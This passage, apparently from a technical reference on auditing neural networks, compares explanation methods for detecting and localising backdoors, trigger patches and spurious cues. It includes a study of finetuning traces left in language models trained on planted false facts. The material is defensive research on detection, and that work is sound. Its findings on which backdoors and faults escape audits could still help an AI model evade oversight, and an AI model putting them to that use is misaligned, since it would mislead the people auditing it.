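Real explanation methods also did better than the ideal heat maps in the experiments of Cardozo and colleagues. On clean images of unaffected classes, the classifier performed at chance with the ideal maps. With real Integrated Gradients maps, it did somewhat better than chance on the flat shapes and reached an accuracy of 0.98 to 1.00 on a second dataset of three-dimensional scenes. People looking at the maps of those scenes could see no obvious sign of a fault. Another method, which uses a network's activations to estimate which concepts it represents, also did slightly better than chance on clean images of unaffected classes, at 0.56 to 0.65. Cardozo and colleagues had no clear explanation for this, but they suggest that a spurious cue can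 change how a network extracts features even for unrelated classes.

Adebayo and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion with their Cause-for-Concern Measure, which compares a faulty network's explanations with a normal network's on the same clean inputs. It uses a standard index of visual similarity on which 1 means identical. A high value means that someone without the cue would probably not notice the fault. For a hospital tag or similar small mark, Guided Backpropagation scored 0.64 to 0.75, while plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) scored 0.32 to 0.42.

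Values as low as 0.32 may not mean that the fault is plainly visible, because the measure has no baseline for two normal networks with different seeds, which might resemble each other just as little. Cardozo and colleagues found a more basic problem when they applied the measure to their artificial heat maps: the ideal maps scored 0.991 and maps of pure noise scored 0.996. So the measure can't show whether clean inputs contain a usable trace. The anomaly score is better suited to this because its denominator compares normal networks with each other.

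Language models provide a further test of the first reply. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that had received extra training on one narrow subject, such as false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 random web texts, subtracted the original's middle-layer activations from the new model's, and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens (words or pieces of words). They then translated these averages into related words, and also added the averages to the model's activations to see how its writing changed.

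The texts had nothing to do with baking, but the words that came out included "culinary". An AI agent that had these results and could ask the models five questions identified the broad purpose of the training for 91 percent of the 33 models. An agent that could ask 50 questions but didn't have the results did so for 39 percent.

These traces depend heavily on how the model was trained. When Minder and colleagues mixed in one ordinary text for every text about the false facts, no agent averaged above 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means naming only the general topic. Broad training of the kind that turns a language model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. The models also tended to learn the false facts less well from mixed data, so part of the trace may have disappeared along with the planted behaviour. Still, the first reply seems true of many faults that researchers plant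 and less reliable for faults that arise in broader training.

The second reply is about usefulness rather than faithfulness, so it doesn't refute the objection. A heat map can accurately explain why the network answered "dog" and still not help a buyer worried about "goldfish".

The detection test explains only the class that the network predicts, but that buyer could ask for explanations of other classes too. Sikka, Sur and colleagues (2020) did this in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*. For each class, they looked for neurons near the output that contributed strongly to that class on clean photographs of something else. If the class was the backdoor's target, the neurons that encoded the trigger stood out, even though no photograph contained the trigger.

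They then raised the activity of the suspicious neurons step by step and measured the network's accuracy. Accuracy collapsed quickly in backdoored networks, as if the trigger had appeared, and fell more gradually in normal ones. A classifier trained on these accuracy curves then classified each network as backdoored or normal. Across more than 1,000 models, the method did about 10 percent better than earlier ones.

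This weakens the objection considerably. The network may process a clean photograph of a dog normally on the way to "dog" and still contain an unusual route to "goldfish", which a faithful explanation of the goldfish class can reveal. But explaining all 1,000 ImageNet classes for the 50 detection photographs and 36 networks would take 1.8 million heat maps per method instead of 1,800. And because Sikka and colleagues also changed the neurons' activity, their success doesn't show that looking at heat maps for other classes would be enough.

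### What a tester can conclude from each result

Faithfulness and usefulness in an audit come apart in most of the four cases.

| Result | Faithfulness | Use in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Detects and localises | The explanations reflect some difference that grows when the fault takes effect, though it may be only the changed label | A warning before use, and a list of photographs to inspect |
| Detects only | The explanations reflect something unusual about the network, perhaps only its training recipe | A reason to question the seller, but no clue where to look |
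| Localises only | The explanations may be fully faithful, if the network processes ordinary inputs normally | No warning from clean photographs, but possible use as a filter on incoming ones |
| Neither | The method, the distance or the choice of unusual photographs may be at fault | None for this kind of fault |

A method that only localises can still be useful to a company that runs the classifier on customers' photographs. The company could score each photograph as it arrives and hold back those with the highest scores. This would catch an attacker as they use the trigger, but it would require 13 explanations per photograph, one from the suspect network and 12 from the references. The low precision for rare triggers would remain a problem.

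Denain and Steinhardt point out that recognising failures is easier than anticipating them. In the localisation test, the tester supplies the failures, whereas an auditor usually has to anticipate them without an example. A method that fails this test is therefore unlikely to help an auditor who has yet to find the failures, at least if the auditor inspects the explanations in a similar way.

The user study by Adebayo and colleagues suggests that even recognition is hard for people. With SmoothGrad heat maps, participants' median willingness to recommend a faulty classifier was 3 out of 5, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible spurious cues. Only TCAV led the warned participants to reject the classifier, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how much a network relies on concepts the user names in advance, so it doesn't help with anticipation.

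### Better averages or better inputs

Taking the highest score instead of the average would avoid dilution. For a fair comparison, the tester would also take each reference network's highest score. Suppose a normal network's scores on a sample of 50 photographs vary independently around 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2. One fault raises every score by 0.1, and another raises one photograph's score to 3.

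| Summary of 50 scores | Normal network | Every score 0.1 higher | One photograph scores 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.00, give or take 0.03 | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Maximum | about 1.45, give or take 0.09 | about 1.55 | 3.00 |

The average is better for the widespread fault and the maximum is far better for the rare one. But a single photograph on which a normal network scores unusually high can decide the result when the maximum is used. A high quantile, such as the score that only 1 percent of photographs exceed, is steadier. But it would miss a fault that affects 1 photograph in 1,000, because normal photographs would still make up most of that top 1 percent. A tester could use both the average and the maximum and accept a higher rate of false alarms.

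Anyone can try this on the published anomaly scores from *Auditing Visualizations* without computing new heat maps. The verdicts on backdoors would probably improve little, because none of the 50 photographs contains a trigger that could raise the maximum. For a fault that affects one ImageNet class, a tester needs about 3,000 random photographs for a 95 percent chance of including at least one from that class.

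Choosing the photographs by class is more efficient. With one photograph from each of the 1,000 classes, the tester is certain to include the affected class. With several from each, the tester can average the results within each class and take the highest average. This reduces the influence of any one unusual photograph without averaging the fault's effect with results from unaffected classes.

This may work for backdoors too. Sikka and colleagues observed that neurons that encode the trigger are also active on normal photographs of the target class, so clean photographs of goldfish could be more revealing than clean photographs of dogs. Cardozo and colleagues' experiments support the same strategy, since clean images of the affected class were much more informative than those of other classes. The strategy would do little for the missing classes, though, because the methods failed even on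 photographs of the right class.

If no available photograph triggers the fault, the tester can try to synthesise an image that does. An optimiser could adjust an image until the suspect network's explanation differs as much as possible from those of the reference networks. A related approach, feature synthesis, constructs images that strongly activate chosen parts of a network. An optimiser can probably also find an image that makes a normal network look abnormal, so the tester would have to run the same search on each reference network and compare the results.

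The search also needs guidance from the scores. If they stayed flat until an exact yellow square was in place, nothing would steer the optimiser towards one. But a practical trigger has to work despite changes in lighting, position and image quality, and a backdoor that responds to imperfect copies of its trigger gives the optimiser more chances to find that trigger.

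## Comparing methods on the same families of anomalies

The five explanation methods are good at finding different faults, so a ranking of the methods depends on which faults the testers planted and how many of each. *Auditing Visualizations* gives results for every family, so anyone can recount them with a family left out or with different weights. (Recounts and calculations that name no source are this reference's own.)

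### Two families decide the detection ranking

The first three rows of the table show how many subtle models each method detected. The last row averages the detection rates of the four subtle families, so the single network trained on blurred faces has as much weight as all six backdoored networks together.

| | Caricatures | Guided Backpropagation | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM |
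|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 subtle models | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Without the 6 backdoors | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Without the 4 spurious cues | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Equal weight per family | 31% | 29% | 29% | 19% | 19% |

Caricatures rank first across all 14 models combined. If the backdoored models are excluded, caricatures tie for last and Integrated Gradients ranks first. If the models with spurious cues are excluded instead, Integrated Gradients ranks last. The four networks with missing classes or blurred faces don't affect the order, because no method detected any of them.

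A ranking might also change simply because six of the 14 models were removed. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) controls for this in tests of language models by comparing a deliberate change of test questions with random subsets. In the same check here, removing six models at random would put Integrated Gradients ahead of Caricatures about one time in eight. It would lead by three detections, as it does without the backdoors, only about once in 500 tries. So the kind of fault affects the ranking here, not just the smaller number of models.

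Equal weight per family leaves Caricatures barely ahead. Let $w$ be the backdoors' share of the total weight on backdoors and spurious cues, the only two families that separate the methods. The detection rates on these two families are then

$$\text{Caricatures: } 0.25 + 0.75\,w, \qquad \text{Integrated Gradients: } 1 - 0.83\,w .$$

The two methods tie when the share of anomalies that are backdoors is $w = 0.47$. Denain and Steinhardt used six backdoors and four spurious cues, so $w = 0.6$. If they had used only three backdoors and the detection rates had stayed the same, $w$ would have been about 0.43 and Integrated Gradients would have come first.

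Rankings of language models have a similar weakness. Sha and Zhao (*BenchScope*, 2026) studied a public leaderboard that averages six benchmarks. Two of the six ranked the models almost identically, so the average counted nearly the same information twice. Dropping one of them moved the leading model to fourth place. When Sha and Zhao weighted the benchmarks at random 10,000 times, the leader changed in 38 percent of the draws. Weighting the four subtle families at random in the same way would put Integrated Gradients first 47 percent of the time and Caricatures first 53 percent.

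Sha and Zhao also prove a limit on combined scores. If two sets of standardised scores have the correlation $\rho$, no combination with positive weights can have a correlation above

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

with both of them. Across the five explanation methods, the correlation between detections of backdoors and detections of spurious cues is −0.70, so the limit is 0.39. Five methods are too few for a precise correlation. Still, any overall detection score is probably a poor guide to how well a method does on at least one of these two families.

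Five of the ten pairs of explanation methods also reverse order between backdoors and spurious cues. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found similar reversals among 15 language models, with 29.5 percent of all pairs reversing order between science questions and questions about art and sports.

Some rankings are more stable than this. *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests how well language models judge the urgency of medical cases, draws its cases from five sources. Leaving out each source in turn changed some models' scores by up to 13.5 percentage points, but the best and worst models stayed the same. A language model that is better overall will probably do better on cases from every source. The detection results show no such general ability, since the method that does best on spurious cues does worst on backdoors.

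Every method detected nine or ten of the ten stark models, so including them raises every method's detection rate but hardly changes the ranking. Caricatures detected 17 of all 24 models, or 71 percent, but only half of the 14 subtle ones. Since the localisation test covers only the subtle models, the fair comparison between the two tests is on those 14, where Caricatures rank first in detection and last in localisation.

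### A steadier order for localisation

Removing the backdoors lowers the attribution methods' average AUROC by 0.13 to 0.16. Their order, however, stays the same.

| Average AUROC | Guided Backpropagation | Integrated Gradients | Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM | Caricatures, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 models | 0.825 | 0.800 | 0.777 | 0.767 | 0.564 |
| Without the backdoors | 0.694 | 0.669 | 0.616 | 0.610 | 0.530 |
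| Equal weight per family | 0.795 | 0.772 | 0.740 | 0.733 | 0.564 |
| Without the backdoors and δ = 1.0 | 0.694 | 0.704 | 0.623 | 0.621 | 0.527 |

Guided Backpropagation beats Integrated Gradients however the four families are weighted, because its average is 0.02 to 0.03 higher in each. But among the spurious cues, this lead depends on one network, the one at δ = 1.0, where Guided Backpropagation scores 0.69 and Integrated Gradients 0.42. The supposedly normal photographs may be the ones this network handles strangely. Leaving out this network and the backdoors puts Integrated Gradients ahead, as the last row shows.

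The order also depends on the type of average. *Who is the Winning Algorithm?* (2026), a paper on comparing algorithms across many datasets, describes average ranks as a common alternative to average scores. For each network, the best of the four attribution methods gets rank 1 and the worst gets rank 4. By average rank, Guided Grad-CAM moves up to second place with 2.5, ahead of Integrated Gradients with 2.7. Without the backdoored networks, it drops to last place with 2.9. The order changes because ranks ignore the size of a gap. A lead of 1.00 to 0.98 on a backdoored network counts as much as a lead of 0.57 to 0.42 on another network.

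*Auditing Visualizations* reports that 31 percent of all localisation results are above the pass mark of 0.7. The attribution methods exceed it in 36 of 56 cases (64 percent), but Caricatures do so in only 13 of 98 (13 percent). Caricatures account for most of the results because each of their seven layers has its own row in the table, while each attribution method has only one. If the experimenters had tested two layers instead of seven, the overall share would probably have been much higher, although no method would have worked better. Weighting the five methods equally gives an overall share of 54 percent.

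Even the best Caricature layer depends on whether the backdoors are included. Layer (4,2,3) has the highest average over all 14 networks, at 0.68. Without the backdoors, layer (3,3) has the highest average, at 0.57.

### A different distance, a different winner

All of these results measure the distance between two pictures using LPIPS with AlexNet. The appendix of *Auditing Visualizations* repeats both tests with VGG and SqueezeNet, the other two networks LPIPS can use. The table gives the number of the 14 subtle models detected, with the number out of all 24 models in brackets.

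| Network used for LPIPS | Caricatures | Guided Backpropagation | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 7 (17) | 6 (15) | 5 (15) | 4 (13) | 4 (13) |
| VGG | 6 (15) | 4 (13) | 6 (16) | 4 (13) | 3 (12) |
| SqueezeNet | 7 (16) | 9 (18) | 5 (15) | 4 (13) | 2 (11) |

Denain and Steinhardt call their detection results robust to the choice of distance. Their main conclusion is robust, since with every distance the methods detect nearly all stark anomalies and miss many subtle ones, but over all 24 models a different method ranks first with each distance.

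Most of the change comes from Guided Backpropagation, which detected four of the six backdoors with AlexNet, one with VGG and five with SqueezeNet. For each family, Grad-CAM detected the same number with all three networks. A plausible explanation is that Guided Backpropagation produces sharp outlines with plenty of fine detail for the networks to weigh differently, while a Grad-CAM map has little because it is a smooth enlargement of a 7 by 7 grid. Nobody seems to have tested this.

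The other two distances also produced the only detections of missing classes. Guided Backpropagation flagged one such network with VGG and one with SqueezeNet, and Guided Grad-CAM flagged one with VGG. These flags are poor evidence that the methods can detect a missing class, because a false-alarm rate of 1 in 13 would produce four or five flags in the 60 tests of the five methods on missing-class and blurred-face networks across the three distances.

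Measuring heat maps and synthesised images with the same distance may not be fair. The anomaly score corrects for scale by dividing by the distances between normal models' pictures from the same method, so a method gains nothing if LPIPS rates all its pictures as far apart. But the division can't correct for a distance that picks up relevant differences better in one kind of picture than in another. LPIPS uses features that AlexNet, VGG and SqueezeNet learned from photographs. These features may suit caricatures, which contain textures and parts of objects, better than coarse heat maps.

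The localisation results show how much this can matter. On backdoors, Caricatures of layer (4,2,3) average 0.85 with AlexNet, far below Integrated Gradients at 0.98. With VGG, the same Caricatures reach 0.94 and Integrated Gradients drops to 0.93. (Only the backdoor columns of the VGG localisation table are usable. All 88 other values consist of a repeated digit, such as 44 or 77, which must be a printing error.)

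One remedy is to count only detections that hold with all three distances. The published rates show how many networks each method detected but not always which ones, so they only set limits on this count. Of the 14 subtle models, Caricatures would detect five or six, Integrated Gradients four or five, Grad-CAM at most four, Guided Backpropagation at most three and Guided Grad-CAM at most two. Guided Backpropagation, which appeared to do best with SqueezeNet, would therefore come third at best.

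Another option, used by Cardozo and colleagues, is to train a classifier on each method's output instead of using a fixed distance. The comparison then suits the kind of picture each method produces. But their experiment needed 200 networks for each cue, which is feasible for small networks that recognise simple shapes and would take a great deal of computation for ResNet-50s.

Caricatures have another advantage in the detection test because their score averages over seven layers. Each network's score therefore rests on 350 pictures for Caricatures and 50 for each attribution method. With AlexNet, each layer alone detected between one and seven of the subtle models, with a median of four, the same as for the two Grad-CAM methods. An auditor who is able to use all seven layers may reasonably do so, but a comparison of which kind of explanation is better should give every method the same number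 of pictures.

### Fourteen networks are fewer than fourteen cases

The six backdoored networks differ in their triggers and shares of poisoned data, but they have the same architecture and training recipe, and the detection test uses the same 50 photographs and 12 reference models for each. Results within the family are therefore likely to be similar. For example, Guided Backpropagation's AUROC rounds to 1.00 on all six networks, so the sixth result adds very little to the first five.

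Statisticians have a simple formula for this. If the results of $n$ models have an average correlation of $r$ with each other, the models contain about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, six backdoored networks are worth 1.7 independent cases and the 14 subtle networks together about 5.8. The value of 0.5 is only an example, since the real correlation is unknown.

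The usual procedure for comparing several algorithms on several datasets ignores this kind of dependence. Demšar introduced it in 2006, and *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) still treats it as the standard. A researcher ranks the methods on each dataset, averages the ranks and counts a difference as significant only if it exceeds a critical difference. For $k$ methods and $N$ datasets, this is

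$$CD = q\,\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}},$$

where $q$ is 2.57 for four methods at the 5 percent level. If all 14 networks count as separate datasets, the critical difference for the attribution methods' localisation results is 1.25. Only the gap between Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM, which is 1.36, exceeds it. If each family counts as one dataset, the critical difference rises to 2.35 and no gap comes close.

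Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, argue against this procedure for another reason. Whether method A is significantly better than method B can depend on which other methods are in the comparison. In the localisation results, for example, the average ranks of Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients differ by 0.5 when only those two are ranked. Adding the two Grad-CAM methods doubles the difference to 1.0, although the results of the first two methods have not changed.

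Benavoli and colleagues recommend comparing two methods with a test that uses only those methods' results, such as the sign test, which counts the cases each method wins. In the detection test, Caricatures detected five networks that Integrated Gradients missed, and Integrated Gradients detected three that Caricatures missed. Two equally good methods would split eight networks at least this unevenly 73 percent of the time. Caricatures' lead of seven detections to five is therefore no evidence that they are better on subtle faults in general.

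Guided Backpropagation has a higher average AUROC than Integrated Gradients in all four families, but four families are too few for a sign test to reach significance at the 5 percent level. If the two methods were equally good, one of them would win all four by chance one time in eight. At least six families are needed for a significant result, even if the same method wins every one.

A sign test ignores the size and uncertainty of each measured difference. *Time for a change* (2016) recommends hierarchical models for comparing classifiers on several datasets. These models use the average difference on each dataset and its uncertainty, and estimate how much the difference varies between datasets. They would suit the localisation test well, because its photographs are grouped by network and its networks by family.

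*Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) notes that a Bayesian hierarchical test can treat very small differences as practically equal. This makes it more cautious than the common signed-rank test, but also more likely to miss a real difference. With only one or two networks in some families, the result would depend heavily on the statistical model's assumptions.

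A simpler approach is to resample the families. The tester repeatedly draws four families at random, allowing repeats, and recomputes the comparison each time. For detection, Caricatures are ahead of Integrated Gradients in 57 percent of draws and behind in 36 percent, with ties in the rest. If the tester resampled the 14 networks individually, as though they were independent, Caricatures would be ahead in about 70 percent. That higher figure overstates the evidence for Caricatures because most of those draws contain plenty of both backdoors and spurious cues, whereas a different group of researchers might have planted only one of the two.

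Training more backdoored networks would show more precisely how well each method finds backdoors, but not how well it finds other faults. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) makes the related point that adding tasks doesn't always make a ranking of AI agents more reliable.

### Faults that are easy to plant

Researchers don't choose families of anomalies at random from the faults that real networks have, so backdoors are probably overrepresented in tests like this one. A backdoor takes a few lines of code and a training run, and the experimenter knows exactly which photographs trigger it. It is much harder to deliberately produce a network with a vague misconception about harmonicas. In the corrected results, backdoors are also by far the easiest faults for heat maps to localise.

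Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 backdoors in three families of four, so that no family outweighs the others. One family used small patches as triggers, another used changes of artistic style, and the third used everyday objects, such as forks, that happened to be in a photograph. The researchers warn that 12 backdoors are few and that planted faults may be much easier to find than real ones, because planting tends to create a strong link between trigger and response.

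This strength varied widely in Casper and colleagues' own networks, where the patches worked on 92 to 98 percent of photographs and the everyday objects on only 31 to 43 percent. The researchers consider the objects perhaps the most realistic of the three, since an ordinary network also learns to associate forks with food.

Once a set of faults is public, researchers can also design methods around it. *BEAGLE* (2023) describes a system that builds backdoor detectors from examples of known attacks. Two of these detectors, one built for patches and one for image filters, were tested on 20 clean networks and 20 with a different kind of backdoor, WaNet. Their accuracy was 50 and 53 percent, no better than guessing. A detector built from WaNet examples reached 93 percent.

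Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) found a broader version of the same problem in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. TrojAI was a US government research programme in which several teams competed to detect backdoors. It ran in a series of rounds, each with its own mix of clean and backdoored models. Techniques that worked for images often failed for text, and the teams had to do a lot of new work for each kind of model.

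The anomaly score is less likely to be fitted to known faults because nobody trains it on faulty networks. But testers still choose the distance, the layers and the photographs, and they may prefer whatever works best on the faults they know. They can guard against this by making every choice using some of the families, then testing on a family they haven't used. For example, *Proactive Adversarial Defense* (2024) trained a system to recognise photographs with backdoor triggers, using five kinds of trigger, and tested it on the sixth.

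The published detection results allow a small experiment of this kind. Suppose an auditor picks the method with the most detections in three of the subtle families and then uses it on the fourth. With backdoors held out, the auditor picks Integrated Gradients, which detects one of the six backdoors, fewer than any other method. With spurious cues held out, the auditor picks Caricatures, which detect one of the four, tying for last with the two Grad-CAM methods. In both cases, choosing by the record on known faults gives the auditor the worst or joint-worst method for the new family.

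### How to make a comparison fairer

The most useful change is to report results for each family separately before any average, which takes no extra work. An auditor worried about backdoors can then look only at the backdoor results. Averages are still convenient, but they should come with their weights and with the results of leaving out each family in turn.

The tester should also plant each kind of fault at several strengths, as Denain and Steinhardt did for adversarial training, smoothing and spurious cues. The results can then show the weakest fault that each method detects, as they did for the series of adversarially trained networks. That threshold is easier to interpret than the fraction of models detected. All the strengths of one fault should still count as a single family in any statistical test.

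The six backdoored networks don't allow such a comparison, because both the trigger and the share of poisoned photographs differ between them. If a method misses a backdoor, either difference could be the reason. Using one trigger with 0.1, 1, 10 and 50 percent of the photographs poisoned would separate the two effects.

A graded series can also reveal a problem with the test. Localisation should become easier as δ increases, but Guided Backpropagation's AUROC rises from 0.72 at δ = 0.1 to 0.80 at 0.5 and then falls to 0.69 at 1.0. With 40 photographs of each kind, that fall could be chance. But Integrated Gradients falls much further between the same two settings, from 0.85 to 0.42, which may mean that the photographs were badly sorted. Without the results at weaker settings, the 0.42 would have looked like an ordinary failure of the method.

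A fair comparison also needs normal models that had no part in setting the threshold. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) has a good design in this respect, testing a detector on 288 networks that find objects in images. For each combination of two datasets and two architectures, there are 18 networks with each of three types of backdoor and 18 clean ones. The experimenters randomly varied the triggers' pattern, size and position and the share of poisoned data, so a detector can't succeed by recognising just one combination of these settings.

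With only eighteen clean networks in the test, a method that flags none of them could still flag as many as 15 percent of clean networks in general. The experimenters also discarded every network whose backdoor didn't work almost perfectly. This makes the labels clear, but it leaves out weak backdoors, which may be the hardest to detect.

Clean controls may not be entirely clean. Reese and colleagues found that ordinary networks often develop weaknesses that work like backdoors, because they learn shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass. If a method flags a control network, the tester should look for such a weakness before counting the flag as a false alarm. The tester should search the unflagged controls just as carefully, because otherwise the method gets credit for the natural weaknesses it finds but no penalty for those it misses.

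## Finding the cause inside an input: planted bugs, triggers and shortcuts

The localisation test ends with a list of suspicious photographs. Trigger highlighting is the next step: for an input that the auditor already knows to be unusual, the explanation must mark the responsible pixels or words, such as a yellow square in the corner. Several groups tested attribution methods on this task between 2020 and 2023, and their results were much worse than the near-perfect AUROCs on backdoors would suggest. (Arguments and calculations below that name no source are this reference's own.)

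### A correct ranking with the wrong region

*What Do You See?* (Lin, Lee and Celik, 2020) gives an example in which a heat map could reveal that a trigger had an effect without showing where the trigger was. The network had a backdoor that made it label any photograph with a yellow square "tench", a kind of fish. In a photograph of a harvester without the square, the heat map highlighted the harvester. With the square in the bottom right corner, the network answered "tench" and the map highlighted some hay.

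This map fails at trigger highlighting but could still succeed at localisation. Normal networks would presumably still output "harvester", with maps that highlight the harvester, so the backdoored network's map would differ from theirs. The anomaly score would then be high, even though none of the maps highlights the square.

A heat map can also locate the trigger without helping to detect the backdoored network. If every network's heat map highlights a bright square, including the maps of networks whose outputs don't depend on it, the backdoored network's map marks the right pixels but its anomaly score stays near 1.

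### How to score a map against a trigger

The experimenter pasted the trigger into the photograph and therefore knows exactly which pixels belong to it. A common measure of how well a map matches them is intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|B \cap B'|}{|B \cup B'|},$$

where $B$ is a box around the trigger and $B'$ is a box around the region that the map highlights. Lin and colleagues find the second box by running an edge detector on the heat map and drawing the smallest rectangle that contains all the edges.

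Their recovering rate tests the cause more directly. They replace everything inside the highlighted box with pixels from the original photograph and count how often the network returns to the correct label. The recovering difference is the share of pixels that still differ from the original after this repair, so lower is better. Casper and colleagues instead correlate the map's pixel scores with a mask that is 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere.

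A map's score depends heavily on the choice of measure. The table shows how five hypothetical maps would score for a 64-by-64-pixel trigger in a 224-by-224-pixel photograph.

| What the map highlights | IoU of the boxes | Correlation with the mask | Trigger left after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the trigger | 1 | 1 | none |
| One in ten of the trigger's pixels, spread out to its corners | 1 | 0.30 | none |
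| The left half of the trigger | 0.50 | 0.69 | half |
| A square twice as wide that contains the trigger | 0.25 | 0.43 | none |
| The whole photograph | 0.08 | undefined | none |

A map that highlights the whole photograph is useless to an auditor, but it gets a perfect recovering difference and a recovering rate equal to the network's accuracy on clean photographs, because the repair restores the original. This map scores poorly on IoU. The sparse map in the second row gets a perfect IoU, though its correlation score is poor.

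### Seven methods on 36 backdoored networks

Lin and colleagues planted backdoors in 36 networks of three architectures. Half had a single trigger, a grey square 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide. The other half had eight target classes each, with triggers that differed in texture, colour or shape. In each group, some networks had the trigger in the corner and others at a random position. The tests started with 100 ImageNet photographs and kept only those that the network misclassified once the trigger was added.

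Four of the seven methods use gradients. The other three alter the photograph and measure how the output changes. Occlusion slides a window over the photograph and hides the part under it. Feature ablation changes groups of pixels together. LIME makes many altered copies, fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs for them, and uses the linear model's weights as scores.

| Method | ResNet-50, 20-pixel trigger: IoU | Recovering rate | VGG-16, 60-pixel trigger: IoU | Recovering rate |
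|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Occlusion | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Feature ablation | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| LIME | 0.57 | 0.97 | 0.43 | 0.60 |

Both examples have the trigger in the corner. On the ResNet-50, Grad-CAM ranks last by IoU and first by recovering rate, because its map highlights the right place but too large an area. If its box always contains the whole trigger, an IoU of 0.16 means the box is about 50 pixels wide, which is plausible for a map whose cells are each 32 pixels wide.

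Occlusion on the VGG-16 shows the opposite. It has the best IoU of the seven, but the repair works on fewer than half of the photographs, because the leftover part of the trigger often still sets off the backdoor. Lin and colleagues also noticed that plain gradients on this architecture marked only the edges of large triggers.

No method was best on every network. LIME had the highest recovering rate on 14 of the 18 networks with eight target classes and on 8 of the other 18. Lin and colleagues conclude that only LIME can uncover the entire trigger, but its IoU for triggers of different shapes was only 0.13 to 0.18. If its boxes contained the whole trigger, they were roughly six times as large as the trigger, so some of LIME's lead probably comes from marking too much of the image.

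### Would a normal network's map look the same?

A heat map can match the trigger for a reason unrelated to the backdoor. In their 2022 study of spurious cues, Adebayo and colleagues compared heat maps with an ideal map that marked only the cue, both for networks that relied on the cue and for normal networks that ignored it. The results below are for a small text tag, and a similarity of 1 means the two maps are identical.

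| Images | Does the network rely on the tag? | Plain gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | yes | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| | no | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | yes | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| | no | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | yes | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| | no | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

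The methods score well on networks that rely on the tag, especially the dog networks, but they score almost the same on dog networks that ignore it, and plain gradients score even higher there. Only the hand X-rays show a clear gap between the two kinds of network, of up to 0.21. Much of the apparent highlighting must therefore come from the tag's appearance. When the cue was a blurred background, which is hard to see, the methods struggled even though the researchers knew what to look for.

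Casper and colleagues used an even simpler control, an edge detector that processes the photograph without using the network. They ran 16 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19, using 100 photographs with a trigger patch. Only occlusion beat the edge detector consistently. Plain gradients, feature ablation, feature permutation, LIME and Shapley value sampling beat it on average, by modest margins. Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which Denain and Steinhardt also tested, did not beat it on average.

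The correlation measure may have favoured methods such as occlusion, whose maps consist of solid blocks like the mask. Guided Backpropagation produces fine outlines, which score poorly even when they are in the right place. But an edge detector also produces fine outlines, so they don't explain why a method would score no better than an edge detector.

Earlier copies of a network can also serve as the control. He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, trained a backdoor into a clean network and saved copies during the training. For each copy, they recorded the probability of the target class on an image with the trigger and the share of the trigger covered by the map's top 10 percent of pixels. A faithful map should mark more of the trigger as the network learns the rule, whereas a map that marks the trigger only because of how it looks would do so from the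 start. In one example with a ResNet-18, the correlation between these two measures was 0.979 for plain gradients and 0.607 for LIME.

This test uses correlation, which ignores scale, so a method that covers only 2 percent of the trigger at the start and 6 percent at the end can still score close to 1 if the rise has the right shape.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a similar experiment that varies the training data instead of the training time. The network learned to recognise dogs, ships and cars, with a patch as a shortcut for "dog". The experimenters added the patch to photographs of ships. When the patch had been more common in training, the network misclassified these ships as dogs more often, and a larger share of the map's top pixels fell inside the patch.

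*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) proposes dividing images into blocks, ranking the blocks by attribution and using a statistical test to compare three models' rankings over a whole dataset. This could reveal a systematic shift too small to see in any single heat map. There is also reason for caution about the maps themselves. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) found that attributions agreed less with the features' known importance after a spurious feature correlated with the prediction was injected.

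### Why the backdoor AUROCs look so much better

These results don't contradict the AUROCs of 0.94 to 1.00 for backdoors, because the tests differ in several ways, most importantly in the measure they use. Localisation requires only that a map look more unusual when the trigger is present, so the map that highlights hay would pass, whereas overlap measures require a map to highlight the right pixels.

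The baseline also differs, and the edge detector shows how much that matters. It beat most of the real methods in Casper and colleagues' test, but it could never pass the localisation test, because it produces the same map of a photograph for every network and so can't reveal anything about a particular one.

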